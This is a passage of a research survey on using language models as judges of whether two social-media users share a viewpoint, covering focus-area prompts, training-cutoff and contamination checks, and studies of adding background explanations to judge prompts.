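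The paper gives no error bars, but chance variation between sets of users is less likely to explain the gain on politics than the gains on the other tests. If scores for individual sets had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 1.5 points on politics, 2.3 on economics and 2.8 on bot detection. On that assumption, the political gain is probably real, the economic gain could be due to chance, and the bot detection gain is indistinguishable from zero.

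The researchers also used the groups to profile news outlets, as in the 2023 study. When they connected users whom ChatGPT had grouped using focus areas, macro F1 rose from 28.50 to 30.17 for factuality and from 34.69 to 36.34 for bias. Accuracy on factuality rose by 0.87 points, or about four of the 444 outlets. Mehta and Goldwasser write that groups formed without focus areas made the predictions worse, but they give no figures. Their study is good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes grouped people by subject in 2023 and that a sentence in the prompt could change its answer, but it does not establish that the sentence made ChatGPT better at recognising shared opinions.

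### Telling the judge what to compare

Someone using an LLM judge today can write the focus area by hand. Newer studies of words, sentences and design ideas give some indication of how much this might help, but none tests whether two people share a viewpoint.

*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes relatedness from similarity, which people often confuse. Coffee and a mug are related because they play different parts in the same scene, while coffee and beer are similar because both are drinks and one could replace the other. Two posts about the same protest are related in roughly the way coffee and a mug are, whatever opinions they express.

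To measure both relations, the researchers gave three language models definitions of similarity and relatedness and a scoring guide, and had them rate 71,346 word pairs. They then trained a small neural network on the average ratings and compared its scores with human ratings of 659 pairs, using Spearman correlation, which considers only the order of the scores. The correlation was 0.667 for similarity and 0.506 for relatedness. Cosine similarity between OpenAI embeddings, which gives one number for both relations, reached only 0.347 and 0.182.

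The network took those same OpenAI embeddings as input, so the embeddings contained more information about the two relations than the cosine score showed. The network also used features from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories, so the definitions in the prompt don't fully explain its success. Still, the ratings that language models produced from explicit definitions were good enough to train another system to distinguish the two relations.

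Comparing sentences is closer to comparing posts. In conditional similarity, a rater scores how similar two sentences are in one stated aspect, from 1 to 5. For example, a sentence about three hot dogs with relish and a sentence about one hot dog with ketchup are alike in the type of food but not in the number of items. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this task, giving them a scoring guide and five worked examples. The models' scores had Spearman correlations of 0.62 and 0.66 with human ratings that other researchers had checked and corrected. Stating the aspect evidently did not make the task easy for these models, even with sentences about everyday scenes.

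Part of the difficulty came from the conditions. One was the colour of a bull, but one of the two sentences never mentions its colour. Many others concerned the number of things. Some raters scored two and three as similar because the numbers are close, and others scored them as dissimilar because they are not equal. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 ratings in the larger, uncorrected training set and judged 69 inaccurate, and about a third of those were serious errors.

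GPT-4o also rewrote vague conditions, for example by replacing "animal" with "species of animal". This raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.67 for a small model trained and tested on the corrected data, but only from 0.685 to 0.694 for the same kind of model trained on the larger original set.

The same problems can arise with focus areas. "Compare their attitudes to the police" is a poor instruction if one user never mentions the police, unless the judge is allowed to answer "not stated". It also leaves open whether a user who wants the officers retrained agrees with one who wants them dismissed. A question such as "Do both users think the police used too much force?" avoids the second problem, though it covers only part of what the users might believe.

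Another approach is to break each text into parts and compare the parts separately. *StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does this for solutions to design problems. For example, two ideas for washing clothes with less water may both use tiny bubbles, but one floats dirt away with them and the other vibrates them to scrub it off. The ideas use the same equipment but work differently, much as two people can discuss the same subject and disagree. StructSim has a language model divide each idea into its purposes, its mechanisms and the means of carrying them out. A program then compares the parts, giving mechanisms the most weight.

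Twelve people with engineering experience saw a source idea with two variants and chose the variant that was more similar to the source. In the 233 cases where most of them preferred one variant, StructSim agreed with the majority 87.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the best embedding method. The researchers deliberately made the test hard for embedding methods by instructing a language model to write the similar variants in different words and to reuse the source's wording in the dissimilar ones. On two of the six kinds of comparison, the embedding methods were right less than 15% of the time, far below chance, because they usually chose the variant that shared the source's wording.

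These results concern embeddings, but Yang and colleagues also tested an LLM judge on a related task. GPT-5.5 rated how novel each new idea was compared with 40 existing ones. It did this once with a plain prompt and once with instructions to compare purpose, working principle and implementation, giving the most weight to working principle. On the engineers' five-point novelty scale, the ideas GPT-5.5 rated highest averaged 2.86 with the plain prompt and 2.94 with the instructions. StructSim's choices averaged 3.21, but this was not a statistically significant difference from either GPT-5.5 average.

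The instructions therefore made little difference to a fairly recent model. Perhaps GPT-5.5 needed a focus area less than the ChatGPT of 2023 did because it already took working principles into account without being told to. Or a model may be unable to apply such instructions reliably while comparing one idea with 40 others. Judging whether two posts agree is a simpler comparison, and these results don't show which explanation would apply to it.

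Both approaches also require someone to know what the dispute is about. A researcher who has followed the protest can ask about the use of force, but one who hasn't may choose a question that doesn't divide the users.

### When opinions on different subjects go together

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), Ma and Powell found that GPT-4o is quite good at connecting opinions on subjects that have nothing obvious in common. A model that only matched surface wording should be unable to do this. The researchers asked 376 US adults how strongly they agreed with 64 statements about topics such as the environment and public safety. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change, for example, also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (r = 0.58).

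The researchers then told GPT-4o how a person had answered one statement and asked it to predict the answer to another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible answer, and calculated how strongly GPT-4o's predictions linked each pair. Across the 2,016 pairs, these links correlated at 0.80 with those in the human answers. For pairs whose embeddings showed little similarity in meaning, the correlation was still 0.77.

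The similarity of the statements biased GPT-4o's predictions somewhat. Where people's answers were less strongly linked than that similarity would suggest, the model overestimated the link in 64% of cases. Where they were more strongly linked, it underestimated the link in 72%. This resembles a mild form of mistaking a shared subject for a shared opinion, in which the model predicts that two attitudes go together because the statements sound alike.

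GPT-4o was much less accurate about individuals than about the general pattern. In a further test, it received a person's answers to three or eight statements and had to predict which of five possible answers they gave to another. It was right 43.5% of the time with three similar statements and 40.4% with three dissimilar ones, compared with 29.4% by chance. Statistical models trained on the survey data, which Ma and Powell used as a rough upper limit, reached 47.7% and 44.4%. GPT-4o came fairly close to that limit, but neither it nor the statistical models could predict these people's opinions reliably from so few answers.

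This is evidence against the idea that language models detect only shared vocabulary, but it also suggests another way a similarity judge could fail. GPT-4o greatly overstated the links between attitudes. Many of its estimated correlations were near 1 or −1, while those among the survey respondents ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. A judge with the same tendency might rate two users as agreeing about the police because both sound progressive, even if one of them has expressed no opinion on the police or holds an unusual one. The judge would then be matching political camps instead of subjects, and giving it a focus area would not necessarily prevent this.

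Knowing which opinions go together helps when posts are indirect, as Körner and colleagues' examples about gay marriage and adoption showed. Ma and Powell tested this knowledge on long-running American debates, which GPT-4o's training data probably covered at length. In a new dispute, the sides may not match the familiar camps. If a town's conservatives and environmentalists both oppose a new bridge, a model that relies on national politics would judge their views to be different even though they agree.

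## Establishing that a topic was absent from training

Researchers use "unseen" in three senses when describing a topic. In the 2023 grouping study by Mehta and Goldwasser, it meant only that the topic was absent from the graph network's training data. ChatGPT was trained separately on much more data, which could have covered the events in the test posts at length.

A topic can also be "unseen" because it arose after the LLM's training cutoff, or because it is older but so rare in the training corpus that the model learned little about it. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detecting training data. Several of these found that language models reproduce a text word for word only after training on it repeatedly. A single newspaper report on a 1990s planning dispute may therefore leave little trace, although a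 model may need fewer repetitions to learn who was on which side than to memorise the wording.

Only the cutoff and the rarity of a topic affect whether an LLM judge knows it.

### New events in old disputes

On 2 May 2022, Politico published a leaked draft of a US Supreme Court decision that would end the constitutional right to abortion. A model trained on data up to 2021 had no information about the leak. Suppose one user had posted "Every unborn child deserves this ruling" and another "My body, my choice, whatever the judges think". The model could still have identified their views as opposed, because Americans had argued about abortion in similar words for decades.

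The post "Find the leaker and prosecute" would have been harder for the model to judge. Republican politicians quickly condemned the leak, so the post suggested that its author opposed abortion, but the model could only have guessed at that connection.

Mehta and Goldwasser's posts about abortion and feminism run until four days after the leak. Their search terms included "prolife" and "prochoice", which are far older than 2022. A researcher therefore has to find out when the slogans and sides of a dispute first appeared, as well as when the event that revived it happened.

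### How much of the 2023 test period ChatGPT's data covered

The test posts in the study run from 2 June 2019 to 6 May 2022. The study used the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page, which describes the model family behind that version, gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021. Microsoft, which also offered these models, lists September 2021 for the March 2023 version, the closest in date to the one in the study. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI described the GPT-3.5 series as trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021.

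ChatGPT's training data ended on 1 September 2021, so it covered the first 27 months of the test period (about 77%) but not the last eight.

Probably more than 77% of the posts were about events before the cutoff. Posts about Black Lives Matter are likely to have clustered around the death of George Floyd in May 2020 and the trial of the officer who killed him in the spring of 2021. Two of the three answers that the study prints as failures involve Floyd's autopsy in 2020 and the inauguration of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris in January 2021, both well before the cutoff. ChatGPT's training data may still have covered the summer of 2021 less fully than earlier months, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

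The dates are less certain for GPT-3, which summarised the users' tweets before ChatGPT compared them, because Mehta and Goldwasser call the model only "GPT-3". OpenAI said the training data ended in June 2021 for text-davinci-003, one of its strongest models in early 2023, and in October 2019 for some smaller models. Data ending in June 2021 would cover about 70% of the test period, while data ending in October 2019 would cover about 14% and exclude Floyd's death.

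The study therefore tested ChatGPT mostly on events that its training data could have covered. Scoring the groups separately for posts written before and after September 2021 would have shown whether the cutoff mattered.

### Matched sets from before and after a cutoff

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison with factual questions in *AntiLeakBench*. They searched Wikidata, a public database that records when each fact began and ended, for facts that had changed. For example, the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and a model with a cutoff before the move could not have learned his new team. The researchers gave the model a version of a Wikipedia article that mentioned the new fact and asked which team Messi played for. They did the same with facts from before the cutoff.

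The 12 models tested commonly scored lower after the cutoff, even though the prompt contained the answer and told the model to use it. An LLM judge also has the texts it compares in its prompt, and these may likewise not fully make up for an unfamiliar topic. But answering a question about a footballer's team is a different task from recognising a shared opinion.

Wu and colleagues also warn against assuming that recent material contains new knowledge. A new exam may reuse an old question, and a new post may repeat an old argument. They kept only facts that had changed after the cutoff and excluded cases where an old fact had become true again, such as a player returning to a former team. The equivalent for viewpoints would be to keep only posts that a reader cannot sort without knowing about an event after the cutoff.

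The main weakness of matched sets is that the later one may be harder, because two protests never differ only in their dates. One way to check is to run an older model whose cutoff precedes both sets. If it also scores lower on the later set, the difference probably comes from the material. Fu and colleagues describe a study that used a baseline system in a similar way to control for difficulty.

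Leaving a time gap between the sets of texts from before and after a model's training cutoff guards against errors in the cutoff date. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes a collection of 5,000 Chinese patents published before January 2023 and 5,000 published after 1 March 2024. The 14-month gap makes it less likely that a patent is put in the wrong set, but it also gives the subject matter more time to change.

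### Counting words and asking the model

For topics older than the cutoff, a researcher can estimate familiarity by counting words in a large public collection of web text. The rarest words are the most informative. If a small town is arguing about a bridge, the words "bridge" and "council" will be common there, but a model whose training data hardly mentioned the name of the bridge, or of the group opposing it, has probably learned little about the dispute. Frequency seems to affect performance. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which several models did better on numerical problems when the numbers were common in their training data.

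A public collection of text is usually only a substitute for the real training data. Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024 and found that none had a disclosed training corpus. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but describes most of the other data only in general terms. Counting mentions of a topic in Common Crawl would therefore cover only part of the model's training data.

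Word counts can also overstate or understate how much a topic appeared in training. A search for "Reyes" finds thousands of people who have nothing to do with the bridge. "All lives matter" consists of three common words whose political meaning depends on their combination. It is also unclear how many occurrences make a dispute familiar.

A quicker method is to ask the model what a term means. If it gives correct details that nobody could infer from the wording, the term is familiar. A vague answer is harder to interpret, because any model can guess that "the bridge crowd" is a group of people somehow connected to a bridge.

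Models also sometimes give a wrong answer when they should decline to answer. Anthropic (2026) tested its models on factual questions in 41 subjects without letting them look anything up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones. Mixing in invented terms is a useful control, because if a model explains an invented protest as confidently as a real one, its confidence is not evidence of knowledge.

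### Tests for memorised text

Statistical tests try to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Many of them use the probability that the model assigns to each word, on the theory that these probabilities should be higher for a text from the training data. Perplexity measures how improbable the words in a whole passage are on average. Another test, Min-k%, considers only the least probable words, because an unseen text should contain more words with very low probabilities.

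Fu and colleagues tried several such tests on models with known training data. For most datasets, they compared 1,000 texts that the model had trained on with 1,000 similar texts that it had not. They scored each test by its AUC, the percent chance that it ranks a seen text above an unseen one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Training phase of the seen texts | Average AUC across tests, by dataset | Best single result |
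|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the main phase, on a very large corpus | 49.0 to 53.3 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning, a later phase on much less data | 52.0 to 74.1 | 99.4 |

Among the tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, perplexity gave the best result, on a medical dataset. The tests barely beat guessing on pretraining data, which is where a news topic would normally appear.

Even a high score may be misleading. When the seen and unseen texts came from different kinds of source, perplexity mostly reflected which source was easier to predict rather than which texts the model had trained on. Posts about an old protest and a new one differ in vocabulary and style, so a test could separate them without detecting whether the model had trained on either.

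Perplexity and Min-k% also require word probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. A test called CDD needs only the model's answers. The model generates one answer by choosing the most probable word at each step and 50 more with some randomness. If many of the 50 are nearly identical to the first, the model may have memorised the answer.

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, fine-tuned small models on mathematics and programming problems and tested whether CDD could identify those problems. Guessing would be 50% accurate. On the largest model, CDD was more than 55% accurate in only 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-k%. When the training set contained a single copy of each problem, CDD was between 50% and 53% accurate. CDD might do better on large commercial models, which memorise more, but a negative result from it is not evidence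 that a text was absent from training.

Tests of whether a specific text was in the training data are also poorly suited to establishing that a topic was absent. A model judging two posts may never have trained on them but have trained on thousands of articles about the same dispute. A perfect test would correctly classify the posts as unseen, even though the model had trained on the topic.

### Why dating is difficult for current models

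Developers' documents often give more than one date for a model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 as the cutoff for both training data and reliable knowledge, but Anthropic's public summary for the same model states that some of the data, including material from its web crawler, was collected up to July 2026. The *Claude Opus 5* page also lists a knowledge cutoff of February 2025 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that this model was trained on data up to July 2025. The earlier date may mark the end of reliable knowledge and the later one the end of all training data.

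A single model can have different cutoffs for different subjects. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card, the cutoff is March 2026, but in some domains the model's knowledge may extend only to January 2025. The card does not make clear whether local politics is one of them, so the model's knowledge may or may not cover a protest from the summer of 2025.

Other developers' pages are simpler but give less information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists one date, 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for its four latest models and refers readers to its Transparency Hub for their training data and reliable knowledge cutoffs. The Hub's summaries for two of these models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, describe the training data but give no date.

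Fine-tuning can add newer information. OpenAI made ChatGPT by taking a model that it says finished training in early 2022 and training it further on conversations with people. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists some users' chats and text from other AI models among the training data. Such chats or AI-generated text could mention a recent dispute even if the training data included no news article about it.

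A model can also receive facts from after its training cutoff through its system prompt or web search. Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to conversations in its own apps. The one for Claude Opus 5 describes events of June 2026, after the model's training cutoff, concerning US export controls on two other Claude models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone who tested Claude's knowledge in the app and then ran the judge through a programming interface, without those instructions, would be testing two different setups. Web search makes a larger difference, because the judge can look up last week's protest before answering.

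A model's release date is a firmer limit on its training data than any stated cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, so that version cannot have trained on anything from August, whichever document is right about the cutoff. This limit holds only if the version stays fixed. OpenAI, for example, lets developers use a fixed "snapshot" of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent.

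### Classifying a topic

A researcher could classify a topic as follows:

1. Choose a fixed version of the model, turn off web search, and use the same system prompt as in the real task.
2. List the events, names and slogans that a reader needs to know to sort the posts, and which side uses each slogan. Find out when each item first became public.
3. Compare these dates with the earliest cutoff in the developer's documents and with the model's release date.
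4. Ask the model several times to explain each item and who supports or opposes it, without showing it the posts. Include some invented items.
5. If an item is older than the cutoff but the model explains it poorly, count its rarest words in a large web corpus.

The topic is familiar if every item predates the earliest cutoff and the model explains all of them correctly. It is unfamiliar if the model explains an essential item no better than it explains the invented items, and that essential item either appeared after the model's release or is almost absent from the corpus. Any other topic is doubtful, including most events between the earliest cutoff and the release date.

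Posts about a single event may need different labels for whether their topic was in the training data. A model released in early 2022 with data up to 2021 could not have learned how people reacted when the US Supreme Court's draft abortion ruling leaked that May. The post "Find the leaker and prosecute" depends on those reactions, but "Every unborn child deserves this ruling" takes a familiar side in an old dispute. Including both in a test of unfamiliar topics would overstate how well the model judges such topics.

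## Giving the judge the facts it lacks

If a judge doesn't know a topic, the simplest remedy is to explain it in the prompt. Suppose a town is arguing about a new bridge, and two residents post the following:

- "Let the river win. See you all at the council meeting."
- "That bridge will wreck the wetlands. Vote no."

"Let the river win" sounds like something an opponent of the bridge would write, so a judge that had never seen the slogan would probably answer that the residents agree. If the posts stayed the same but the prompt also included the line "Supporters of the bridge use 'Let the river win' to mock its opponents", the first resident would appear to support the bridge, and the verdict should change from "same" to "different".

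The judge would still have misread the slogan if given a focus area such as "Compare their views on the bridge", because a focus area specifies only what to compare.

The best controlled evidence on whether judges use such explanations comes from other tasks: judging whether requests are safe, grading answers to factual questions, and checking whether a cited document is still in force. Studies of political stance are closer to this report's subject, but they mostly use familiar topics.

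### Explaining new slang to safety judges

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges on whether users' requests to a chatbot were safe. For one experiment, annotators wrote 194 English requests (61 unsafe, 133 safe) containing slang or references to events from after July 2024. They tried to make each request impossible to judge without knowing the new term, and wrote a short explanation of that term. Each judge saw the requests without explanations, with the correct explanations, and with explanations taken from other requests.

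The correct explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average. Alloula and colleagues describe this as a 10% increase, so the average must have risen from about 0.60 to about 0.66. If F1 measures the detection of unsafe requests, a judge that called everything unsafe would score 0.48. Even with the explanations, the judges still made many mistakes. Irrelevant explanations had little effect, which suggests the gain came from the information rather than the longer prompt.

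Individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with explanations. Two weaker models, Command A and Llama 3.1 70B, became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 once they had the explanations.

Some judges also did well without explanations. The best reached an F1 of 0.67, about the average for judges given explanations. Alloula and colleagues suggest that these judges had trained on some of the terms or had picked up other clues in the wording. Prior training is plausible because ten of the 13 judges came out in 2025 or 2026. The researchers chose July 2024 because it was close to the training cutoff of many of the judges, but they did not test which terms each judge already knew. For the newer judges, many of the terms would count as doubtful rather than unfamiliar.

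The researchers repeated the experiment with 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required regional knowledge. Explanations gave no consistent benefit this time, probably because most of the judges had already learned the regional terms in training.

### Counting changed verdicts

Alloula and colleagues also measured how often an explanation changed a judge's verdict. For a judge j and N requests, this flip rate is

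Sensⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{ fⱼ(xᵢ ⊕ cᵢ | s) ≠ fⱼ(xᵢ | s) }.

Here xᵢ is a request, cᵢ is its explanation, s is the safety policy and fⱼ is the judge's verdict. The expression in braces counts as 1 if the verdicts with and without the explanation differ, and as 0 if they match.

The same measure works for pairs of posts. Suppose a judge compares 20 pairs and gets 12 right. When given explanations, it changes six verdicts, five from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Its flip rate is 6/20, or 0.30, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. A second judge with the same initial score and flip rate changes three verdicts in each direction, so its accuracy stays at 60%. The flip rate shows only that the explanations had an effect, so we also need accuracy to tell whether they helped.

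Some flips are also just instability. The judges that changed their verdicts most often after correct explanations tended to change them often after irrelevant ones too. Nemotron Safety Guard, a model trained specifically for safety judgments, had the highest flip rate with both kinds of explanation on both sets of requests. Alloula and colleagues treat sensitivity as a trait of the judge, but an irrelevant explanation contains no facts that should change a verdict, so the flip rate with irrelevant explanations is a useful baseline.

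### Weak and strong expectations

Alloula and colleagues explain why some verdicts change and others don't by comparing the judge to someone updating a belief using Bayes' rule. Training gives the judge an expectation about what a text means. An explanation can overturn that expectation if it is weak, but may not if it is strong.

In the bridge example, suppose the judge starts at odds of 3 to 1 for "same", and the explanation of the slogan favours "different" by 10 to 1. The odds become 10 to 3 for "different", and the verdict flips. If the judge had started at 50 to 1 for "same", that explanation would have left the odds at 5 to 1 for "same", and the verdict would not have changed.

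The researchers could not observe these expectations directly, so they used word frequency as a substitute. They counted words in samples of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and scored each request by its rarest word. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words, and about twice as often on the requests with new terms as on the multilingual ones. About 25% of the words in the requests with new terms were missing from the web sample, compared with about 3% in the multilingual requests.

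This fits the account but doesn't establish it, because a judge may also keep a verdict that was already right. One request asks why people online keep writing "learn Chinese". According to the explanation, this is a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, who may end up playing in China. None of the judges changed their verdict, and Alloula and colleagues suggest that the usual meaning was too close to what a reader would expect. But the request looks harmless under either meaning, so even a judge that understood the explanation had no reason to change its verdict.

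By contrast, the judges changed 38% of their verdicts on a request that used "LeBron", a famous basketball player's first name, as a sexual euphemism. The name is common, but the request makes little sense if "LeBron" means the player. "Let the river win" is more likely to mislead because its obvious reading makes sense but is wrong.

### When the judge overrides what it is given

A better test of the account is to give judges information that contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this with factual questions in *Judging Against the Reference*. An LLM judge normally receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For example, they changed the name of Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge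 should then mark the candidate answer "Bing Russell" correct because it matches the reference.

They tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The failures were worst on science questions whose replacement answers came at random from other questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, replaced reference | Matching answers accepted after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
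| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched the replaced reference. It could follow the procedure, since it was nearly always right with the original references. When the replacement was an answer the judge believed, the gap in accuracy between original and replaced references almost disappeared for all judges. The gap was also smaller for questions about fast-changing facts, which models are likely to know less well. These results support the idea that judges resist new information when they have strong expectations, and they are encouraging for topics that are truly unfamiliar.

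Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in stronger models. This is true of larger models within some families, but GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on every set of questions, and the reasoning version of Qwen did far better than the ordinary one. But prompting GPT-4o, an older model, to reason step by step increased its loss on the science questions with random replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Prompting it to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

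The replacement references were false, whereas an explanation of a slogan should be true. A judge that refuses to believe that Bing Russell was Mowgli's enemy is disobeying its instructions, but it is right about the book. A judge might also resist a true explanation if a familiar phrase has come to express a different viewpoint. For example, a judge that learned "All lives matter" only as a general statement about equality might not accept that the phrase had become a retort to "Black lives matter".

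### When the judge stops reading the texts

Judges can also rely too heavily on what they are given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. They took 48 cases in which a newer document had replaced an older one, and asked judges to check answers that cited the older one. The judges saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, none of which stated that one had replaced the other. They could also see a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

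With a correct record, the four judges caught all or nearly all of the outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as current. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
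|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did better without the record than with an incomplete one. The third column is the most worrying, because "no replacement recorded" was true and the judges still missed replacements they could infer from the texts. They usually passed the answer without comment. In a later run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other three did so in three or fewer.

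When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the judges recovered most of the correct detections they had lost, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 judged 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. It wrongly reported none of them as replaced when it trusted the record, and eight after the warning. It had also made eight such errors without any record, so the warning seems to have made it ignore the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

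This looks like the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found, but one explanation could account for both results. Judges may have firm knowledge of basic science and only a vague idea of which internet standards are current, so they override the information they are given about science but follow the information about standards. However, Shah and colleagues did not test the judges' knowledge of each standard. They note that the judges may have treated the record as authoritative because nothing in the prompt suggested otherwise.

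An accurate but incomplete briefing can lead a judge to misread someone's viewpoint. Suppose the briefing states that Councillor Reyes has backed the bridge since January but omits that she changed her mind last week. One resident writes, "Glad Reyes finally saw sense and dropped the bridge." A judge that relies on the briefing may take praise for Reyes as support for the bridge, even though the resident wrote that she had dropped it.

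### Background information in stance detection

Stance detection is closer to judging similarity of viewpoint. A model reads a text and decides whether its author supports, opposes or is neutral towards a named target, such as face masks. Two people with opposite stances have different perspectives on the target, but two with the same stance may still disagree about the details.

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, gave eight language models background information about 12 targets, including Donald Trump, abortion and school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding Wikipedia text lowered accuracy for every model on all three tweet datasets. GPT-4o mini, for example, lost 9.1 points on the COVID-19 dataset. Text from a web search lowered accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

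The models tended to shift their answers towards the stance they perceived in the background text, and these shifts were more often wrong than right. In a further test, four of the models were told to use the information without adopting its stance, but performance still fell in most cases.

Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) had more success with short descriptions in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*. They had GPT-4o mini describe each target in at most 200 tokens (word pieces) and gave the descriptions to four other models. The descriptions raised the average macro F1 in seven of eight settings (four sets of tweets, each with and without worked examples in the prompt). GPT-4o mini also wrote notes on the aspects of the target each tweet referred to, but these more specific notes lowered the average in all eight settings.

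The counts for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, show why:

| Tweets | Information added | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 859 about US politics and social issues | Description of the target | 114 | 73 |
| 859 about US politics and social issues | Note on the tweet | 147 | 120 |
| 9,263 about company mergers | Description of the target | 738 | 746 |
| 9,263 about company mergers | Note on the tweet | 680 | 1,321 |

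On the political tweets, the specific notes corrected more errors than the general descriptions did, but they also caused many more. In most of these new errors, a model assigned a stance to a neutral tweet. Notes containing words that expressed a stance were harmful on three of the four sets.

The two studies used some of the same COVID-19 tweets but reached opposite results, with GPT-OSS-20B gaining 5.7 points of macro F1 from the short descriptions. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and Beck and colleagues could recover only 1,017 of the 6,133 tweets. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Nguyen and Kim found no relation between the length of the background text and how much harm it did. Both studies found that slanted background information misleads models, and a short definition of a face mask has less room for slant than an encyclopedia's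 account of the controversy.

Another option is to show the judge what else a user has written. The first resident's earlier posts might show support for the bridge even if nobody explains the slogan. Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, found that summaries of users' past posts helped, and that a few well-chosen political posts worked better than a larger random selection. Beck and colleagues used each user's ten most similar tweets, which on average helped with the COVID-19 tweets and hurt with those about mergers.

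### Stance on topics after the cutoff

These stance experiments don't test a judge that lacks the facts, because most of the targets were famous long before the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o mini could describe the targets only because its training data covered them. For a protest that happened after the cutoff, a person or a web search would have to supply the description.

Studies of "zero-shot" stance detection have limited relevance here because an "unseen target" is usually just one for which a classifier has no labelled examples, as in *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025). *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more recent disputes, including tariff increases and the discharge of wastewater into the sea. Its system, which adds facts from a database to short Japanese tweets, reached an F1 of 79%. That figure combines all the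 tweets, regardless of any model's training cutoff, so it can't show how the system performs on events the model had never encountered.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) compared models' fact-checking accuracy on claims from before and after their cutoffs. GPT-4o classified 73% of the older claims correctly and 80% of the newer ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 66% to 80%. Ignorance of recent events is unlikely to have made the models better, so the newer claims were probably easier. Still, accuracy need not fall after the cutoff, although Wu and colleagues found that it did with changed facts from Wikidata.

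### What carries over to comparing viewpoints

A judge can combine a short note about an unknown term with a text that uses it. This is the finding most likely to apply to other tasks, because the step isn't specific to safety. The size of the gain is less likely to apply, because a safety judge also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which an explanation of slang doesn't settle.

Safety judges may also be unusually resistant to new definitions. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the multilingual experiment, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although more than 15% should have changed. When the labels were "1" and "2" and the prompt didn't mention safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Developers train models extensively on what counts as unsafe, but probably much less on what counts as the same perspective, so a similarity judge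 might follow explanations and definitions more readily. But Ma and Powell's results with GPT-4o suggest that models strongly associate certain political opinions with each other, and a local dispute may not fit those associations.

Explanations also have different effects when the judge compares two texts. If both residents had written "Let the river win" sincerely, they would agree whatever the slogan meant, so explaining it should not change the verdict. A low flip rate on such pairs would therefore not show that the judge ignores explanations. A slanted explanation could do more damage than it does with a single text, because if it pulls the judge's reading of both posts towards the same side, the judge will find agreement where there is none. None of these studies tested this, but it follows from the drift that Nguyen and Kim observed.

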